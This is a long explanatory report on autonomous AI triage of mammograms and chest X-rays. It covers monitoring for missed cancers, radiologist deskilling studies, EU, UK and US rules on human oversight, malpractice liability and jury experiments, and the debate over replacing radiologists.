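These numbers hold only if the re-readers miss nothing. If they catch only 70% of the cancers, the sample has to grow to about 23,000. The re-readers will also suspect cancer in women who don't have it, and the programme has to recall those women to find out. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled about 12 of every 1,000 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, 16,000 re-readings would lead to about 190 recalls.

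Hospitals can audit chest X-rays much more easily because misses are more common. In the Danish test of ChestLink, one of the 130 cleared X-rays had a critical finding. If that is the normal rate, re-reading about 1,000 cleared X-rays would reveal a doubling. But the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single miss.

### Other ways to look for misses

Brady and colleagues also suggest running a second AI on the same scans. Radiologists could then read the scans on which the two AIs disagree. Suppose 10,000 cleared mammograms contain five cancers, and a second AI flags 500 of them, including two with cancer. If the radiologists recognise both cancers, they will find one for every 250 mammograms they read, compared with one in 2,000 in a random sample. French researchers have tested AI to check for missed cancers in mammograms classified as normal or benign, according to the commentary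 co-written by Chae. A second AI could do the same for mammograms that the first AI had cleared.

This is an efficient way to find individual misses, but it can't replace random re-reading as a measure of how many there are. Both systems may miss the same kinds of cancer, especially if their makers trained them on similar images. A machine upgrade could also lower both systems' scores at once.

Software can also raise an alarm when images differ from those the AI was trained on. This works before anyone knows whether the AI has made a mistake, so it is one of the few checks that can prevent misses as well as count them. It is most useful for detecting changes in machines or image processing.

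Cancer registries provide the final count of missed cancers, including those a re-reader would also have missed. To use them, a programme has to keep the AI's result for each woman and link it to any later diagnosis. The researchers testing Google's AI found that local screening services' records of interval cancers could be incomplete, and had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. Even complete records arrive late. If a fault began in January 2027, a British programme would still be learning in 2030 about cancers missed because of it. Registries are therefore better for confirming that a system was safe than for deciding when to switch it off.

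### Who takes over when the AI stops?

Returning a site to full radiologist reading protects patients only if enough radiologists are available to do it. The shortage that makes autonomous AI attractive also makes them harder to find. Nash and colleagues cite a forecast that the UK will have 40% fewer radiologists than it needs by 2028.

With double reading, the small site's 18,600 women a year require 37,200 readings, enough work for seven readers at the British minimum of 5,000 each. If the AI clears 60% of the mammograms and two radiologists read each of the rest, about 14,900 readings remain, enough for only three readers. A site that keeps three readers can't suddenly do the work of seven. But if it keeps all seven, each will read about 2,100 women's mammograms a year, less than half the minimum.

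Neighbouring sites could lend staff if only one site had a problem, but not if a faulty update reached every site at once. In the national example, full double reading would add 300,000 readings a month, the work of 720 people each doing the British minimum number of readings. A screening programme could delay appointments for a few weeks or temporarily use one reader instead of two, and either would probably do less harm than trusting faulty software. A hospital that relies on AI to report X-rays of ill patients is less able to wait.

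Somebody would also have to re-read mammograms that the AI cleared before the alarm. If a fault went unnoticed for a month at the small site, that would add 930 examinations to the full workload. In its announcements, Vara describes how ATMON changes the reading of new mammograms but doesn't mention re-reading earlier ones.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The radiologists who take over must also still be good at reading scans without AI. The best-known evidence that doctors can lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without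 it in the three months after.

The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The results are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points to several weaknesses in the study. It was observational, and the patients before and after AI's introduction may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. It is unclear how the researchers selected all the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking for adenomas, which can strongly affect how many are found. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or other trends could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani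 also urges caution about blaming AI alone.

The result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised detection. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to be sure.

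A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
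|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The results make a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland unlikely for the experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors improved after AI, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All of them had also gained experience in the meantime, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

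Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills, but less so about an emergency return to full reading, because radiologists would have to perform well from the first day.

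### Radiologists and trainees

There is very little evidence about loss of skill in radiology itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss in any group of clinicians, the Polish study. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study at a Swedish hospital, says researchers still need to find out whether and how much it happens in radiology.

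The closest experiments involve trainees. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a French study by Chassagnon in which AI raised eight trainees' sensitivity on chest X-rays from 43% to 53% and their specificity from 90% to 94%. Their performance returned to its starting level when they stopped using AI, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from it. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) also studied eight trainees, who scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built in. Neither study provides much evidence about a specialist who has used AI for ten years.

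AI seems more useful when it is part of teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 trainees learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, nearly as high as those taught by an expert (54) and well above those who studied alone (38). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

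In these studies, AI assisted people who still examined the images or the bowel themselves. With autonomous triage, radiologists no longer see the normal scans that the AI clears. This matters most for trainees, who are still learning what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest giving trainees selected normal X-rays, or having them write a second report on some that the AI has cleared. Those second reports could also be used to audit the AI, but trainees would probably miss more disease than specialists, so the audit would need a larger sample.

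A screening programme could practise for an AI failure by not letting the AI clear mammograms at each site on randomly chosen days, perhaps one in ten. On those days, radiologists would read every mammogram without knowing which the AI would have cleared. Women would benefit from any cancers found, and over time the programme would collect as many re-readings as from a one-in-ten sample. It would also learn whether its staff could still handle a full worklist. It would lose about a tenth of the work that AI saves.

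## Who answers for a missed finding, and what does the law allow?

Monitoring can show a hospital that its AI has missed cancers, but not who should answer to the patients. Patients and courts know whom to question if a radiologist signed the report. It is much less clear who is responsible if software cleared the scan alone, and in some countries the hospital would have broken the law by using it that way.

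| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that clears scans alone | On sale for chest X-rays and mammograms | Unlawful for X-rays, mammograms and CT | No radiology product cleared by late 2025 |
| Must a person evaluate every scan? | Probably not under EU law, but national rules can require it | Yes, if the scan uses radiation | Yes for mammograms, under federal law |
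| Who is liable if nobody read the scan? | Unsettled, but makers face stricter product liability from December 2026 | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### How Europe classifies the software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11, which the Johner Institute quotes, puts most diagnostic software in class IIa. Software belongs in class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

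ChestLink has a class IIb certificate, which is surprising because a missed lung cancer can kill. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) put software that would clear prostate MRI scans by itself in class III under EU law. An independent "notified body" has to assess devices in both classes, but in class IIb it can examine the technical documents of a representative device from each group instead of those of every device.

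A certificate lets a company sell its software for a stated purpose throughout the EU. It doesn't require countries to pay for that use or drop their own rules about who signs reports. For example, ChestLink's certificate covers reporting without a radiologist, but Lithuanian payment rules still require a radiologist's signature.

### Does EU law require a check of every scan?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The device regulation has no such requirement of its own, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. In guidance on how the two laws fit together, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), made up of member state representatives, explains that AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III count as high-risk.

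The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the results, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting.

Lawyers and radiologists disagree about whether this allows a hospital to keep a human on the loop rather than in it. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* says the Act does not allow autonomous medical AI and requires constant supervision, including correcting results. Shojaei and colleagues think "oversight" could mean checking each result or checking that the system works properly. They argue that reviewing every scan would defeat the purpose of autonomous triage, and may be unnecessary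 if the software clears scans about as safely as expert radiologists do.

The wording supports Shojaei and colleagues' interpretation. Article 14 explicitly requires people to verify individual results for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for medical scans but didn't. They also had little reason to mention levels of autonomy if they meant to forbid autonomous systems.

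The best argument for the stricter reading is that overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". A family doctor who receives an automatic "normal" report has this ability, because they can ask for a radiologist's opinion, but they have no reason to use it unless something about the patient seems wrong. The Act requires the ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", which probably leaves room for autonomous triage, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

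The MDCG also recognises in its guidance that human intervention can be dangerous. Its example is a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person interrupt a critical part of the operation if that would put the patient at risk. Similarly, a radiologist's check doesn't make patients safer if it overturns more correct results than wrong ones.

Supervising the system would still take a lot of work. Shojaei and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans, scanner operators report poor images, and urologists and pathologists report cancers found in cleared patients. Under the AI Act, hospitals must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where missed cancers are often found years later, so a programme would be wise to keep its logs much longer.

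The European Society of Radiology wants regulators to define who may oversee each kind of AI. Its statement, *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), says that software for interpreting images may need a radiologist's oversight and that medical staff remain responsible. It doesn't say that a radiologist must read every scan. The society also wants research on how mental workload affects oversight, since a tired radiologist may supervise badly.

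### The rules after the Digital Omnibus

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone using AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the main duties for these systems until 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the AI Act, the duties apply to these older systems only if their design changes significantly. ChestLink and Vara's system could therefore remain outside Article 14 for some time after 2028.

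Industry groups had asked for medical devices to follow a single set of rules, but the final compromise kept them under both the AI Act and the device regulation, according to Taylor Wessing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission can stop parts of the AI Act from applying where another law already has an equivalent requirement. The human oversight requirement seems unlikely to be one of those parts, because the device regulation has no equivalent. A separate proposal from December 2025 would remove most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices, and Taylor Wessing expects that argument to continue as lawmakers revise the device rules.

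Since February 2025, radiology departments have had a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*. The Omnibus weakened this duty from ensuring that staff know enough to taking measures that support their knowledge.

### Why Britain requires a human signature

British law requires human involvement in reporting X-rays because they expose patients to radiation. The regulations allow an exposure only if its expected benefit justifies the risk, and an X-ray has no benefit until someone evaluates it. Under NHS guidance, only trained human operators may be responsible for this evaluation, and Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is therefore illegal in the UK. The person who signs the report does not have to be a radiologist, since trained radiographers also report X-rays.

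The rule is a crude way to decide when AI needs supervision, because it was designed to control ionising radiation and so doesn't cover MRI. It would stop a hospital from letting ChestLink clear a chest X-ray but not from letting Spine AI grade a spine MRI, although a missed tumour can be equally serious on either scan.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Nash and colleagues think this includes a clinical diagnosis, so hospitals would have to let patients opt out and keep enough staff to read their scans. It is less obvious that a decision is "solely" automated when a family doctor receives the automatic report and decides what to do next, though a doctor who simply passes on a "normal" result has decided very little. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025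 relaxed the British version of the rule for many automated decisions, but kept tighter limits on those that use health data.

From May 2024 to March 2025, the British medicines regulator ran a pilot called AI Airlock, which studied problems with real medical AI products to inform future guidance and rules, according to the UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* called for a national monitoring system and a national deliberation on liability. The Society of Radiographers' *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* reports that the college's president joined other professional bodies in calling for clear accountability. Better device regulation alone wouldn't make autonomous reporting legal, because the radiation rules would still require a human evaluator. Nash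 and colleagues want the profession, makers and regulators to agree on what level of safety would justify changing those rules.

### Two barriers in the United States

The FDA allows some autonomous AI. In 2018 it authorised LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease. But under its category for radiology software that moves urgent scans up the queue, the software must not remove any scan from the queue, and the usual reading must remain the default for every case. Software that clears normal scans doesn't fit that description, so its maker would probably have to persuade the FDA to create a new category.

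Mammograms face a second barrier because regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a physician with specified qualifications to interpret each examination, and the report must name that physician. Even if the FDA cleared software for autonomous triage, an American clinic could not adopt the approach imagined in the Córdoba trial, which would leave low-risk mammograms unread by a radiologist. A state can't remove this federal requirement by changing its own rules.

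### If a radiologist signs, and if nobody does

A radiologist who signs a report can be sued for missing a finding, but a miss isn't always negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Courts ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. An American jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

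Using AI as an assistant doesn't usually shift this responsibility to its maker. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if AI caused harm, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

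That instruction makes little sense when no health professional has looked at the scan. Nash and colleagues describe disagreement over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should then be liable, and expect court cases to help settle it. A hospital might be negligent if it used software on patients the certificate didn't cover, ignored an alarm or failed to tell the manufacturer about a scanner upgrade. The manufacturer might be liable for a faulty update.

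A new EU directive makes claims against software makers easier. From 9 December 2026, member states must treat software as a product for liability purposes, and injured patients won't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. This could still be difficult if the software works as advertised. Suppose a maker states that its AI will miss one cancer in every 5,000 mammograms it clears, and the AI does exactly that. A woman whose cancer it missed may be unable to show that the software was defective or that the hospital was negligent.

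The same thing can happen when a radiologist misses a subtle cancer without being negligent. But with autonomous triage, the hospital knows roughly how many such patients there will be and has accepted the risk on their behalf. It would be fair for hospitals and makers to compensate these patients without proof of fault, using some of the money they save on readings.

### What jurors think of overruling AI

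A radiologist who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong leaves awkward evidence, because the record shows that the software found the disease. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors and described two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

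| What the jurors learned | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it much more harshly if the AI had been right. Bernstein suspects people tend to think of AI as nearly infallible. He says telling jurors its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. Hospitals and AI makers could help by publishing those rates, which patients also need to judge the software fairly.

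Real verdicts are probably harder to predict than these results suggest. Participants answered individually after reading a short description, while a real jury hears witnesses and discusses the case. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, although a settlement depends partly on what each side expects a jury to do.

Fear of lawsuits may lead radiologists to accept AI findings they believe are wrong, giving patients unnecessary scans and tests. A false alarm is unlikely to lead to as costly a lawsuit as a missed bleed. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiologists in the Stockholm screening trial dismissed, in meetings, more than 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. If they had done so in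 the United States, each dismissal of a real cancer could have been used as evidence against them.

In March 2026 the same group reported that the order of reading also affects how jurors assign blame. In the new experiment, 282 people considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the result.

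This double check could protect a hospital's radiologists much more than it protects patients. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, reading the images before seeing the AI's ratings did little to stop radiologists from following the wrong ones. The double check also takes longer, which matters in a department that bought AI because it was short of staff.

People other than American jurors may also penalize doctors for disagreeing with AI. Tacconelli and colleagues asked members of the public in the United States and Germany, as well as German doctors, to judge a doctor's choice of dose for a cancer drug. The patient was harmed in every version of the case. The versions differed in whether the AI recommended the standard dose or a different one, and in whether the doctor followed its advice. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 to 7, with 7 the most reasonable.

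| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every pair, participants thought the same treatment was more reasonable if the AI had agreed with it, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. German doctors rated a nonstandard dose almost the same as the standard one if the AI had recommended the nonstandard dose. Choosing a dose isn't the same as reading a scan, but German courts rely on doctors like these as experts.

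### Is the reviewer there to take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can likewise absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

A radiologist who signs AI results all day fits this description if the hospital allows only a few seconds for each. Experiments on automation bias suggest that the radiologist will miss many of the AI's mistakes. The signature still makes the radiologist responsible for them, while the hospital benefits from the time saved and the maker points to its instructions. Laws that require a signature without guaranteeing time for a proper reading can make this worse.

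The best reply is that patients need someone to hold to account. Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that removing the radiologist also removes the clear chain of responsibility, leaving the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to dispute who is at fault. A patient can ask a named radiologist for an explanation, complain to the licensing body or sue. Knowing this may also make the radiologist more careful. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so the company benefits from keeping them in the loop. His argument may still be right, and nobody has yet shown that patients could easily get answers from a hospital and a software company at once.

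A hospital could instead name one radiologist as responsible for the AI service, with the authority to set its threshold, order audits and switch it off. This radiologist wouldn't have to glance at every scan, and would answer for decisions they had made themselves. They could explain to a patient why the hospital trusted the software. They often couldn't explain why it missed that particular cancer, but a radiologist who missed a faint shadow might not be able to explain that either.

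EU law already holds makers of medical devices accountable in another way, by requiring them to report serious incidents involving their devices, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. Shojaei and colleagues would treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant prostate cancer as an incident, and a cluster of them as a suspected serious incident. The deadlines start when the maker suspects a link to its device, so they help only if someone connects the cancer with a scan the AI cleared, perhaps years earlier.

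### The argument over replacing radiologists

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA in a 2020 letter to hold off on autonomous AI. They argued that scanners and imaging methods varied too much and that there was no reliable way to ensure an algorithm kept performing well. AuntMinnie reports that they wanted supervised AI to be more widely used and proven safe first. They suggested starting autonomous AI on a different task, finding conditions such as emphysema or osteoporosis on scans taken for other reasons.

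Both organisations represent radiologists, and the job they suggested would add findings without replacing a radiologist's reading. Even so, later evidence from scanner upgrades in Grampian and differences between machines in Switzerland supports their technical worries. The trials in Spain and Sweden have made the case for AI in mammography much stronger than it was in 2020, but they don't show that a hospital could detect a gradual decline.

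Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, took the opposite position in March 2026. He told a panel that, if regulators allowed it, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz wanted AI to read screening mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. This change would save money and, Katz argued, could give more women access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital system with tight margins, agreed.

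David Lubarsky, who runs a neighbouring health network, told the panel that its AI is wrong about three in every 10,000 negative results for women not at high risk. That is slightly below the clearing threshold of 3.6 in 10,000 in the earlier worked example, but the figure means little unless we know how long the network followed the women.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause patients harm and death. Some harm is almost certain if a programme clears enough scans, as the 11 cancers in Córdoba show, but radiologists also miss cancers, and women who can't get screened are harmed too. The studies closest to Katz's plan took place in Europe, where two readers usually check each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist does, so the savings and risks would both be different.

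Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was "deeply disappointed" and asked management to "value healers over algorithms". It supports technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but not technology that replaces it. Both the union and Katz have an interest in the outcome, since the union has to protect its members' jobs and Katz has to balance a budget.

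Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, challenged the savings from AI at an April meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS). According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, radiologists' labour costs less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million a year. The system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years, so replacing every radiologist would close less than 8% of the gap, before paying for the software. These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will rescue a hospital's finances, but not to doubt the claim that it could let hospitals screen more women with the radiologists they have.

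### What patients say

Few patients seem to want AI to work alone. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5% of respondents supported autonomous AI. But they don't give the wording of the questions, and they attribute the survey to the Royal College of Radiologists while citing an article in an American journal, so it is risky to treat the 5% as a measure of British opinion.

The wording of a survey question could change the answer considerably. People asked "Should AI replace your radiologist?" may compare software with an attentive specialist. Asking whether they would accept an AI's "normal" report today or wait a month for a radiologist's would be closer to the choice some British patients face. A fair survey would also give the error rates of both and explain who would compensate the patient for a missed cancer.

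Whatever patients prefer in general, Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label AI-generated reports, explain how to get a radiologist's opinion and let people opt out of autonomous reporting. If a hospital offered that choice, the opt-out rate would be better evidence of what patients want than a survey about a service they have never used.
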